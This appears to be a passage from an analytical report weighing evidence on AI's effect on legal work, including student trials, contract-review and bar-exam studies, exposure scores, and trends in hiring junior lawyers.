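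The finding that the tools helped still stands, but the time savings of 12 to 37 percent are the relevant results for estimating hours, staffing or bills.

### When checking is quicker than searching

A third trial shows more clearly how time is spent. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the creditor without a trial. In Los Angeles, court staff first check that the creditor's papers meet a list of legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for this work using GPT-4.1. It recommends an answer on each requirement and shows the supporting passages from the file.

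After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with files averaging about 55 pages and a limit of ten minutes per case. Students with the AI assistant spent 26 percent less time on each requirement and were 5.3 percentage points more accurate. Unlike in the other two trials, a website recorded the times, so the result does not depend on students logging their time honestly or carefully.

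The assistant saved the most time when students had to search the file for the answer. They had to look through several pages of evidence to check the date of the last payment, which determines whether the creditor sued too late. Students with the assistant did this 34 percent faster and were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for those without it. They had to look in only one place to check that the file contained a contract or statement showing the debt, and the time saving was 7 percent, which could be chance. Tracing who had owned the debt took more reasoning, and the time saving was 18 percent, which could also be chance.

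*Building a Better Lawyer*, by Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, found in an experiment with 206 law students that they worked 30 percent faster when AI highlighted the important passages in a complaint. Worledge and colleagues report that AI summaries of the complaint improved neither speed nor quality. Perhaps highlights take readers straight to the evidence, whereas careful readers of a summary still go back to the original.

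The students reviewing default judgments caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some on points that unaided students got right. They also added little to the assistant's accuracy. On the date of last payment, the assistant was right 87 percent of the time alone and 88 percent with a student. On whether the creditor had asked for more than its complaint allowed, it was right 93 percent of the time alone and 91 percent with a student. These small differences may be due to chance, but they suggest that human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, at least when the reviewers are new to the work.

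The court's own staff are more experienced than the students and spend about four minutes on a case, so they may have less time to save. The court could instead benefit from better decisions. It had rejected none of the 92 default requests that the researchers sampled, although six had defects serious enough for rejection.

### Practising lawyers

There is much less evidence on lawyers at work. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have timed practising lawyers with and without AI on their own matters. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI come out slowly while the tools change quickly, and that each covers particular tools on particular tasks. LawFuel's *Law Firms Are Rolling Out AI Faster Than They Can Measure Changes* (2026) reports research by the legal education company BARBRI, which found that firms are introducing AI faster than they can measure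 its effect on how lawyers work.

The best-known law firm figures come from trials that Ashurst ran with 411 partners, lawyers and other staff between November 2023 and March 2024. City A.M.'s *Landmark report reveals GenAI's time-saving impact on legal work* reports time savings of about 80 percent on drafting UK corporate filings, 59 percent on industry research reports and 45 percent on first drafts of legal briefings. These savings are far larger than those in the student trials, perhaps partly because a first draft is only part of the job. If a briefing takes ten hours, four of them for the first draft, cutting drafting time by 45 percent saves 1.8 hours, or 18 percent of the total. Ashurst was also assessing tools it might adopt, and a firm has less reason than an independent researcher to publish disappointing results.

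Results are more favourable when surveys ask legal professionals whether AI helps them. After the Ashurst trials, 77 percent of the lawyers surveyed agreed that AI helped them reach a first draft sooner, according to Legal Futures' *GenAI helps lawyers overcome 'blank page syndrome'*. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) cites a field study by Chien and Kim in which 90 percent of legal aid professionals said they were more productive after a month with AI tools. Neither percentage measures how much time people saved, and those who reported a benefit could each be saving only five minutes a day.

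Studies of workers in general do estimate the total, and it is small:

| Evidence | Who | How researchers got the figure | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 59 law students | Randomized trial, students' own logs | 12–32% of a task |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | 127 law students | Randomized trial, students' own logs | 12–37% of a task, on five of six tasks |
| Worledge and colleagues | 66 law students | Randomized trial, times recorded by a website | 26% per requirement |
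| Ashurst | Law firm staff | The firm's own trials | 45–80% of particular documents |
| Danish study | Workers in 11 occupations | Users' estimates | 2.8% of working hours |
| Suh and Oh | Korean workers | Representative survey | 3.8% of working time |

The Danish estimate comes from a 2024 study cited in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), and the Korean one from Suh and Oh's *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026). Both estimates are compatible with the trials. Someone who uses AI for a fifth of the week, and does that part in 19 percent less time, saves 3.8 percent of the week (0.20 × 0.19 = 0.038). Lawyers spend more time reading and writing than most people, so their savings could well be larger, but time spent in meetings, calls and negotiations limits them. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* also describes a six-month study in which regular users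 of an AI tool spent 31 percent less time on email, while their time in meetings did not measurably change.

Saving time does not necessarily lead to shorter hours or more output. Suh and Oh found almost no correlation between the time workers saved and changes in their output, because workers mostly took the savings as leisure on the job. Lawyers with billable-hour targets have a reason to spend the time on chargeable work instead. In an August 2025 LexisNexis survey, reported in Legal Support Network's *LexisNexis generative AI survey*, 56 percent of UK lawyers in private practice who used AI said they spent the saved time trying to increase their chargeable work, and 53 percent said they had a better work-life balance.

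AI could save time on every task without reducing a firm's hours if enough lawyers find more chargeable work. Clio, which sells software to law firms, finds that AI is raising billable hours, according to the Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026). Zhang and colleagues report that hours at the largest US firms were nearly flat in 2025. We can't tell from either finding how many hours lawyers would have billed without AI.

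Managers' reports are less positive than lawyers' own. *Law firms with real-time data reap bigger AI returns* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of 133 senior decision-makers at US and UK law firms, only a small share of whom said their firms consistently see clear returns from technology, including AI, in areas such as speed and revenue. Both kinds of report can be true, because a lawyer can draft faster without changing the firm's financial results.

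### What the trials leave out

The students in the drafting trials received assignments with the facts already gathered. In the contract task, for example, they knew what the homeowner and the painter had agreed. A lawyer would have to find that out from the client, who might leave out something important or change their mind after the first draft. AI may help with this work, but the trials did not measure how much.

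The trials also timed only the students' work, not the review a partner would then do in a firm. GPT-4 saved the students about 39 minutes on the complaint, worth $119 at the $185 hourly rate for junior lawyers in the 2012 survey of trial lawyers. That would pay for about 25 minutes of a senior lawyer's time at $290 an hour. The saving would disappear if the partner needed 25 minutes longer to check a draft written with AI, but it could grow if the draft was clearer and so quicker to read. Without timings for the review, we can't tell which would happen.

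Short assignments also don't show what happens over a long matter. The longest task averaged about four hours, while one side of the typical contract dispute described earlier requires more than 360 hours of lawyers' and paralegals' time. Over months, a lawyer gets to know the file and reuses earlier work, which could make AI less valuable. An error in an early memo can also spread to every document that relies on it.

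The students also earned a flat fee, so finishing early did not reduce their pay. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers who bill by the hour have a reason to take longer, and that the time savings may not carry over to practice. They argue that competition and client pressure limit this. That seems plausible for a company whose in-house lawyers check each invoice, but less so for someone who hires a lawyer once in a lifetime.

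### The age of the models

All these tools are now old. The version of GPT-4 that the students used in 2023 could take in only two or three pages of text at a time, so they had to paste cases in piece by piece, which several complained slowed them down. Current agents can read a whole folder of files. Choi and colleagues expected their results to understate what AI could do, because specialised tools were already better, lawyers would have more practice than the students, and the models would keep improving.

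They were probably right about the time it takes to produce the same document. Repeating either drafting trial with a current model would most likely show larger gains in both speed and quality. But the two trials suggest that better models do not always save more time. GPT-4 cut the time by 12 to 32 percent and did little for quality. More than a year later, o1-preview raised quality substantially on four tasks but cut the time by only 12 to 28 percent. The trials used different tasks, so the comparison is loose.

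How much time faster drafting saves also depends on how much of the task is drafting. If a student spends 60 minutes of a 160-minute task reading the assignment and checking the result, a tool that drafts instantly saves at most 100 minutes, or about 63 percent. The student can save more only if the tool also speeds up the reading and checking, as the default judgment assistant did by pointing to the evidence, or if the student checks less.

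People may well check AI output less as the tools improve. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters put in less effort and attention when the AI they used was better. If lawyers react the same way, a trial with a current model would record the skipped checking as time saved. With only a few dozen documents per task, the trial could easily miss the rare serious error that checking would have caught.

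## From a contract-review experiment to claims about an industry

People often treat a result about one legal task as a forecast for the whole industry. For example, *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024) compared six language models with junior lawyers and legal process outsourcers on ten contracts. It reported a cost reduction of 99.97 percent and announced "a seismic shift in legal practice". All five researchers worked for Onit, which sells software to corporate legal departments.

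The best model did roughly as well as the junior lawyers, which was impressive for early 2024. But the 99.97 percent cost reduction doesn't account for the cost of checking the model's work, and contract review is usually only part of what a client pays for.

### Ten contracts and a checklist

The ten contracts were real procurement agreements from the United States and New Zealand, with the names changed. Each reviewer got background on the deal and a checklist of the client's standards. For each standard, the reviewer had to decide whether the contract met it and point to the relevant clause.

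One standard required immediate written notice of a data breach. The contract required each party to "promptly notify" the other but didn't mention writing. Senior lawyers marked the standard as not met, while GPT-3.5 and Google's Palm2 marked it as met.

The answer key was the majority view of a group of senior lawyers, who often disagreed. Their consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.72, where 1 means perfect consistency. Alpha rises with the number of people in the group, and Martin and colleagues do not report that number. If there were three senior lawyers, an alpha of 0.72 implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between any two of them. Another group could well have produced a somewhat different key.

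The scores combine two measures. Recall is the share of the real issues that a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of the reviewer's flags that turn out to be real issues. The F-score is

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and a perfect reviewer scores 1.

| Reviewer | Finding issues (F-score) | Locating them (F-score) | Minutes per contract | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
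| Outsourcers | 0.87 | 0.77 | 201 | $36.85 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 4.7 | $0.25 |
| Junior lawyers | 0.86 | 0.67 | 56 | $74.26 |
| GPT-4 (32k version) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 2.1 | $1.24 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 1.6 | $0.02 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 2.1 | $0.02 |
| Palm2 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.7 | $0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.4 | $0.05 |

The November version of GPT-4 scored within 0.02 of the junior lawyers on both measures, a gap too small to rank them on ten contracts, especially with a disputed answer key. GPT-4 found 91 percent of the issues, compared with about 85 percent for the juniors, but 17 percent of its flags were false alarms, compared with 12 percent of theirs. That tradeoff probably suits a lawyer who will check the result, because a false alarm is easier to spot than an issue nobody flagged.

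No model matched the outsourcers on both measures. The November version of GPT-4 equalled them at finding issues but was well behind at locating those issues in the contract. The 32k version came within 0.03 of the outsourcers at locating issues but was worse at finding them. Martin and colleagues call the 0.03 gap trivial and conclude that models now work at the outsourcers' level, but that conclusion combines the best scores of two different models.

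### What the 99.97 percent leaves out

The headline saving comes from comparing a junior lawyer's cost of $74.26 with a model's 2 cents. Martin and colleagues attribute the 2 cents to the fastest model, but the fastest model was Palm2, which cost 3 cents. Only Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1 cost 2 cents, and both were worse than the junior lawyers at finding issues. The model that matched the juniors cost 25 cents.

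Correcting this hardly changes the percentage, since 25 cents is still 99.7 percent less than $74.26. The larger problem is that the comparison leaves out the cost of having someone check the model's work.

The study's own figures give a price for checking. A senior lawyer took 43.46 minutes per contract at a cost of $75.92, or about $105 an hour, so a 15-minute check costs $26.20. The 15 minutes is an assumption, because the study did not time anyone checking AI output. The table shows how the saving changes with who gets checked and how thoroughly:

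| Checking by a senior lawyer | Cost with GPT-4 | Cost with a junior lawyer | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.25 | $74.26 | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes, AI's work only | $26.45 | $74.26 | 64% |
| 15 minutes, both | $26.45 | $100.46 | 74% |
| Full review, AI's work only | $76.17 | $74.26 | None |
| Full review, both | $76.17 | $150.18 | 49% |

If the organisation would have used the junior's review unchecked, the saving disappears once checking the AI takes more than about 42 minutes. If a senior lawyer would have checked the junior's work, AI still saves a lot. Law firms normally check juniors' work, so the rows that include checking for both the AI and the junior are the better guide for them. But a company might let a junior in-house lawyer approve a routine supply contract alone.

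Outsourcers are much cheaper than junior lawyers, so replacing them with AI saves less. If a senior lawyer spends 15 minutes checking only the AI's work, using AI saves 28 percent of the outsourcer's $36.85 cost. The saving rises to 58 percent if the senior lawyer also spends 15 minutes checking the outsourcer's work.

Writing and testing the models' instructions took an average of 16 hours, which would add a set-up cost of about $1,677 at the senior lawyer's rate. That is $168 per contract if spread over ten contracts, more than twice the cost of a junior's review, but $1.68 if spread over 1,000. Martin and colleagues point out that juniors and outsourcers need about as much instruction, so the set-up cost matters most to an organisation whose staff already know the checklist.

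Models have improved greatly since this study, and a current one would probably do better on the same checklist. But newer models still make mistakes in contract work. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them at Thomson Reuters, and the models scored between 68 and 77 percent on contract understanding. That test differs from the checklist in this study, so the scores do not show how much models have improved on checklists.

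Better models would increase the saving mainly by making it safe to spend less time checking their output. Cutting the check from 15 minutes to five would raise the saving, compared with a junior lawyer whose work isn't checked, from 64 to 88 percent. Making GPT-4 free would add only a third of a percentage point.

### From a task to a matter

A client with a deal or a dispute pays for the whole matter. The effect of AI on the cost of that matter is

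**saving on a matter = task's share of cost × share of the work where lawyers use AI × net saving after verification**

Suppose an acquisition costs $100,000 in legal work and contract review accounts for 10 percent of it, or $10,000. The lawyers use AI on 80 percent of the contracts, and the net saving on those is 64 percent. Then the saving on the matter is

0.10 × 0.80 × 0.64 ≈ 0.05

or about $5,100. Even if AI reviewed every contract for nothing and nobody checked it, the matter would cost only 10 percent less.

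The same tool could matter far more to a business that mainly reviews contracts. If the task makes up 70 percent of its costs, the tool would save about 36 percent of total costs (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.64). This is the best argument for the study's prediction that AI will disrupt outsourcers, although the 64 percent would be lower if reviewers were paid outsourcers' wages.

Most lawyers would use AI for several tasks, and the savings add up. If AI helped with 80 percent of the work in tasks that make up 60 percent of the bill, and cut the cost of that work by 30 percent after accounting for checking, the matter would cost about 14 percent less. So AI could save a larger share overall than it saves through contract review alone. The formula also assumes that the amount of work stays the same, and it gives the supplier's cost, which may differ from the price the client pays.

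A second Onit study shows that a large percentage can mean little when the task is cheap. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 50 real and invented legal invoices containing 492 separate charges. The reviewers had to decide whether each invoice complied with the client's billing rules, such as limits on expenses.

The two best models agreed with an expert panel on 92 percent of invoices, compared with 72 percent for experienced lawyers. On individual charges, the best model's F-score was 0.81 and the experienced lawyers' was 0.43. Whitehouse and colleagues again reported a saving of 99.97 percent and described a "seismic shift".

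But an experienced lawyer's review cost only $4.27, about 0.04 percent of a $10,000 invoice, so a free review would save the client almost nothing. Finding improper charges could be worth much more. The models' accuracy is a good sign for that, but the study did not measure how much money clients would recover.

Clients may also choose not to dispute a charge that breaks the rules. The reviewers said that in practice they would depart from the guidelines in about 20 percent of decisions, and allowing for this raised their agreement with the panel from 72 to 78 percent. The panel members agreed strongly on which charges to dispute but much less on why, scoring 0.33 for their reasons on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that the human reviewers lacked the background they would normally have on each matter.

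### From ten contracts to an industry

To get from the contract study to a "seismic shift", a reader has to accept six further steps. Martin and colleagues acknowledge some of the gaps:

| Step in the argument | Missing evidence | Do Martin and colleagues acknowledge the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten procurement contracts represent contracts in general | Results on more contracts and other types | Yes. They call for a wider range of contracts and a larger answer key. |
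| Completing a checklist amounts to reviewing a contract | Results on redrafting, negotiation and deciding which risks to accept | Partly. They want to study negotiation, and say weak scores for locating issues could limit a model's ability to mark up contracts. |
| A model's answer is a finished review | The cost of verification | Partly. They mention the need for supervision but leave it out of the cost. |
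| Contract review represents a junior lawyer's job | Results on the rest of the job | Yes, but they still predict less demand for entry-level lawyers. |
| Lower costs make legal services more accessible | Evidence that suppliers pass on their savings | No. Their only reservations concern quality and supervision. |
| Firms will adopt a tool that works | Evidence on how firms decide | No. They suggest that resistance may have more to do with protecting established interests. |

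The early steps are easier to defend than the later ones. A model that handles ten procurement contracts well will probably handle many others well, and researchers could easily check this by testing it on more contracts. But more of these tests would not show whether law firms lower their prices or companies hire fewer lawyers.

The study's design was better than its headline. It gave people and models the same task, whereas many benchmarks have no human comparison. It also recorded time and cost as well as accuracy, and published the instructions and some of the models' errors.

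### Passing the bar exam

Another common argument starts from AI scores on the exam people must pass to become lawyers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use, at 298 out of 400, or about the 90th percentile of test-takers. GPT-3.5 had scored at about the 10th percentile.

Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the rest from six essays and two practical writing tasks that supply the legal materials. The passing mark in most of these states is 270.

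Katz, Bommarito and Gao ran the test with the legal AI company Casetext and concluded only that such models have the potential to support the delivery of legal services. Katz's university, Illinois Institute of Technology, went much further in its press release, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), saying the result proved that AI could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans".

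Critics first attacked the percentile. The 90th percentile came from a chart of people who took the Illinois exam in February, when many candidates are retaking it after failing in July. In Illinois, 68 percent of candidates passed a recent July exam and 43 percent passed in February, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, recalculated GPT-4's percentile against other groups:

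| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. About 62 percent of first-time takers scored below GPT-4, and 31 percent scored below the passing mark. That leaves 69 percent who passed, of whom GPT-4 beat

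(62 − 31) ÷ 69 ≈ 45 percent

This comparison is a harsh one, since someone who only just passed would rank at the very bottom.

Katz and Bommarito stood by their estimate of the 90th percentile. They told Reuters it was conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set back students' learning. But neither reason justifies comparing GPT-4 with February's candidates. July's candidates are more typical, so Martínez's estimate of the 68th percentile better reflects how GPT-4 compared with people taking the exam.

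Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part of the bar exam with GPT-4 and got almost the same result, 75.6 percent against the original 75.7. The essay scores are less reliable because the original graders had no official marking guide or training as bar examiners, and at first they knew they were marking GPT-4's work. Even so, GPT-4 scored 28 points above the usual passing mark, so the essay scores would have to be badly wrong for it to have failed.

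GPT-4 is now an old model, so the dispute is mostly historical. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 12B, a small and cheap model, passed the multiple-choice section of Japan's 2026 bar exam with 101 points out of 175 when it could look up the law. Two larger Japanese models with the same help failed, with scores of 92 and 82.

Most models still struggle with long legal writing, though the best one did fairly well. *GPBam* (2026) tested 32 models on complete legal opinions of the kind that German law students write in exams. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.4 out of 100, while the median model scored 30.2.

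Even a perfect exam score would be weak evidence about the industry, because no client pays a lawyer to answer multiple-choice questions. The score is useful only as a sign of other abilities. Martínez points out that the exam tests general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and that its tasks differ from a lawyer's.

Passing the exam is also weaker evidence that a model can do legal work than that a person can. A law graduate who passes can usually also phone a client, notice that a document is missing and ask for it, while a model that passes may not be able to do those things reliably. Even models that do well on short legal questions miss something on most long assignments.

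### How law came to rank first for exposure

The third argument begins with an exposure score, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could affect. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, ranked legal services as the most exposed industry in the United States.

The method starts with a US government database that describes more than 800 occupations in terms of 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. People recruited online rated how closely each ability relates to language modelling. An occupation's score is the average of these ratings, with more weight on the abilities the job uses most.

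Suppose a simplified version uses only two abilities, and people rate written comprehension at 0.9 and hand steadiness at 0.1. If a lawyer's work is 90 percent written comprehension and 10 percent hand steadiness, the occupation's score is 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If a surgeon's work is 40 percent written comprehension and 60 percent hand steadiness, the score is 0.42. An industry's score combines the scores of its occupations.

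The method doesn't test whether a language model can write a good contract, and it leaves out the cost of checking one and the rules about who may give legal advice. Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" because it leaves open whether AI replaces workers or helps them. Their example is telemarketers, the most exposed occupation, who might lose their jobs to bots or use AI to suggest what to say next.

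The scores also seem to reflect office work in general more than language models in particular. An earlier version covered ten kinds of AI, including image recognition and video games, and ranked legal services fourth. Restricting it to language models moved law into first place, but the new occupation scores correlated at 0.98 with the old ones. Because removing nine of the ten technologies barely changed the scores, they are weak evidence of what language models will do to lawyers.

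Another widely used score, which Tyna Eloundou and others introduced in 2023, is based on tasks instead of abilities. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if it would also need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Euronews' *How AI will reshape work* (2026) puts theoretical AI coverage of legal occupations at 89 percent on this measure.

The 89 percent figure does not mean that AI could replace 89 percent of lawyers or save 89 percent of their time. Doubling the speed of a task saves half the time it takes. If a lawyer spent 89 percent of their hours on tasks with a score of 1, and AI exactly doubled the speed of each, the lawyer would save 44.5 percent of their total hours. The law students in the randomized trials saved less than half their time even on tasks that suited AI, although they used older tools.

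### What people use AI for

Theoretical scores describe what AI could speed up, and usage data from AI companies shows some of what people do with it. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, a March 2026 study by the economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, compares the two. It counts a task as covered if it is theoretically feasible and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks that Claude does automatically get full weight, and tasks where it helps a person get half. The study then weights each task by the time workers spend on it.

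In computing and mathematical occupations, theoretical coverage was 94 percent but observed coverage was only 33 percent, even though people in these occupations use Claude the most. Anthropic suggests several reasons why people do not use AI for feasible tasks, including legal restrictions, the need for special software and the need for a human to check the result. All three are common in legal work. AI still cannot do some legal tasks at all, such as representing clients in court.

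If legal work had the same ratio of observed to theoretical coverage as computing, its observed coverage would be about 31 percent (0.89 × 33 ÷ 94). If AI saved 20 percent of the time on that work, after subtracting the time spent checking its output, lawyers would save about 6 percent of their hours. This is only a rough illustration, partly because observed coverage counts assisted work at half weight and is therefore lower than the share of tasks where people use AI.

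Observed coverage could also be too low because it includes only Claude, so a lawyer who uses ChatGPT does not show up in the data. It also measures how often people use AI, not how well the AI does the job. In January 2026, Anthropic found that its assessment of which jobs are exposed changed when it accounted for Claude's success rate and the importance of each task.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) includes a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, who said AI could do a larger share of their work than observed coverage suggested. More than a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. These users are not typical workers, since about 30 percent had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US employees. Their answers also concern what AI could do, so they do not show how much work people have handed over.

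If exposure scores predicted job losses, the most exposed occupations should have the worst prospects. Anthropic compared observed and theoretical coverage with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for each ten-point increase in observed coverage, but had no such relationship with theoretical coverage. This is a weak test because the projections are themselves forecasts.

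An older example shows more clearly how such scores can fail. Before language models, researchers estimated that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to moving abroad. A decade later, Anthropic notes, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. Companies could have moved much of that work, but the estimate did not show whether they would want to, or how many new jobs would appear in the same occupations.

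## Hiring and training of junior lawyers

Many people expect AI to affect junior lawyers first. Juniors do much of the reading, research and first drafting that language models are good at, and a firm can employ fewer of them without dismissing anyone by recruiting fewer students. Roberts and Wilkins, in their essay for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, give the usual reasoning that AI takes over work that follows rules, even complicated ones, as in contract review, while lawyers keep the work that needs judgment, which takes years of practice to acquire.

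The largest US firms have stopped increasing their graduate hiring, and by some counts they are hiring fewer graduates. But they made most of these hiring decisions before legal AI tools were very useful, so the figures are weak evidence about AI's effect.

### What an associate earns for the firm

Take an associate who records 1,800 hours at $600 an hour. The firm collects 85.6 percent of the value and spends $500,000 on the associate's pay and overhead. The firm's profit is

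1,800 × $600 × 0.856 − $500,000 ≈ $424,000

These figures are illustrative. For comparison, the median starting salary at firms of more than 500 lawyers was $225,000 for the class of 2025, according to *Strong Entry-Level Legal Employment Persists Despite Sharp Drop* (2026) from the National Association for Law Placement (NALP), which tracks the jobs of US law graduates. A firm also pays for bonuses, benefits, office space and support staff.

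Now suppose AI cuts the associate's billed hours by 30 percent and nothing else changes:

1,260 × $600 × 0.856 − $500,000 ≈ $147,000

Profit falls by 65 percent, a much larger drop than the drop in hours, because the associate costs the firm as much as before. At about 970 hours, the firm would only break even.

A firm's profit from ten such associates would fall from $4.2 million to $1.5 million. Seven associates working full hours could do the same work and earn the firm a profit of $3.0 million. So a firm that bills by the hour and can't find more work has a strong reason to employ fewer associates. If clients paid fixed fees instead, the revenue would stay the same and each associate would become more profitable.

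### Why a firm might keep its juniors

The firm could also keep all ten associates busy by finding 43 percent more work (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43), so that each handles more matters. Some could spend the saved time on harder work, such as joining a negotiation in their second year instead of their fourth. That helps the firm only if clients will pay for a second-year associate's time there.

Partners' time may limit how much work there is for junior lawyers. Suppose a partner has 500 hours a year to review associates' work, and each assignment takes an associate 20 hours and the partner two. The partner can review 250 assignments, enough to keep 2.8 associates busy. If AI cuts the associate's time to 14 hours but the review still takes two, those 250 assignments keep only 1.9 associates busy. More demand from clients wouldn't create work for another junior unless the firm also found another reviewer.

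If AI also cut the review to 1.4 hours, the partner could handle 357 assignments and would again need 2.8 associates. So the number of juniors a partner can use depends on whether AI speeds up checking as much as drafting. The drafting trials did not time any partner's review. A shortage of reviewers would also make experienced associates more valuable, because they can check drafts themselves.

### Counting new hires

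Four sets of figures track hiring of new US lawyers, and each measures something different. SurePoint's *Law School Hiring Report* (2026) covers entry-level associates who join the Am Law 200, the 200 US firms with the highest revenue. *Employment for the Class of 2025* (Gray and Taylor, 2026) uses NALP data on where graduates are working about ten months after law school. NALP's *Law Student Recruiting Moves Earlier as Employer-Sponsored Hiring Expands, New Report Finds* (2026) gives the average number of second-year students per office in firms' summer programs. The Law Reporters' *US Law Firms Increasingly Favour Experienced Lateral Hires Over Fresh Graduates* (2026) cites figures from the legal data company Firm Prospects on all associate hires and the share who come straight from law school.

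| Source | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurePoint | Entry-level associates joining the Am Law 200 | 7,417 | 7,426 | +0.1% |
| Gray and Taylor | Graduates of that year's class at firms of more than 500 lawyers | About 7,130 | 6,588 | −7.5% |
| NALP | Second-year summer students per office | 9 | 8 | About −11% |
| Firm Prospects | New graduates among associate hires | About 11,800 | About 9,300 | About −22% |

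The last row is calculated from rounded percentages. Firm Prospects reported 24,441 associate hires in 2025, down 5 percent, and the share who were new graduates fell from 46 to 38 percent. The summer figures are also rounded, so the actual decline behind a drop from nine to eight could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 percent.

SurePoint's count of new graduates hired by the Am Law 200 has been nearly flat since 2022, when it was 7,489. Gray and Taylor found that hiring of new graduates at the largest firms fell for the first time since the class of 2014. Both findings can be right because a firm with fewer than 500 lawyers can still rank among the top 200 by revenue. Mergers complicate the NALP count because when two firms of 300 lawyers combine, their new graduates are counted in the largest category.

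The 22 percent fall is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Firm Prospects counts far more associate hires than SurePoint does in the Am Law 200, so smaller firms might account for the difference. But SurePoint found that entry-level hiring at midsize firms rose 26 percent in 2025, from 1,658 to 2,086. NALP's data cover more than 97 percent of graduates from accredited US law schools, so its smaller decline deserves more weight.

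Little changed for the graduates themselves. The class of 2025 was 7 percent smaller than the class before it, so the share of graduates who went to the largest firms barely moved, from 18.3 to 18.2 percent. About 93 percent of the class had jobs, the second-highest rate NALP has recorded. A record 84.6 percent were in jobs where the employer requires a law licence or expects the graduate to get one.

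SurePoint reports that 49,783 students started law school in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before. If firms hire only as many graduates as they do now, graduates in 2028 will find it harder to get law firm jobs, and someone looking only at the employment rate might blame AI.

Hiring news from 2026 is mixed. Law360's *Legal Services Hiring Is 'Firing On All Cylinders,' Recruiter Says* reports that the US legal sector gained 1,000 jobs in July, its fourth straight monthly gain, though that figure includes support staff and experienced lawyers. The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson said its 2026 summer program was its largest ever, according to Law360's *Munger Tolles To Expand Summer Associate Revamp In 2027*. SurePoint cites a Citi survey in which 86 percent of large firms planned to employ more associates through 2027, but only 35 percent planned larger first-year classes.

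The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports that advertised paralegal vacancies in Britain have fallen by more than 60 percent since 2023, while the number of qualified solicitors has kept growing. AI could well be part of the reason, but firms may just be advertising less because fewer paralegals are leaving. Neither figure covers trainee solicitors, the closest British equivalent of first-year associates.

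### Decisions made two years earlier

Large US firms hire almost all their new lawyers through summer programs for second-year students, as LSAC's *2025 1L Class* explains (LSAC is the Law School Admission Council). A student typically accepts a summer place more than two years before starting full-time work. At the end of the summer, about 97 percent receive an offer to return after graduation. The size of a class of new associates therefore depends mostly on how many summer places firms offered two years earlier:

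| When firms made most offers | Summer program | Graduating class | Average summer class per office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 10 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 8 |
| Spring 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Not yet reported |
| Spring 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Not yet reported |

The largest firms hired fewer graduates from the class of 2025 mainly because they had offered fewer summer places in 2023. That summer, students in the first GPT-4 trial were still pasting in cases a few pages at a time. NALP reported in March 2024 that the 2023 recruiting cycle was the weakest since the Great Recession and that firms had hired 35 percent fewer experienced lawyers in 2023 than in 2022. If firms had been replacing juniors with AI, they would have had no obvious reason to cut experienced hiring so sharply at the same time.

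The lag does not rule AI out completely. A managing partner who tried GPT-4 in 2023 might have expected it to do juniors' work by 2025 and recruited fewer students in advance. That decision would be based on a forecast about AI, so it would not be evidence of whether the tools later saved enough time to justify it.

Large firms will probably have a smaller class of 2026 because their summer 2025 programs were smaller. Leipold notes in *NALP: Accelerating Recruiting Trends Amidst Market Slowdown* that summer classes at the largest firms were the smallest since 2012. Firms made their summer offers in 2024, when AI tools had improved but were still far less capable than today's agents.

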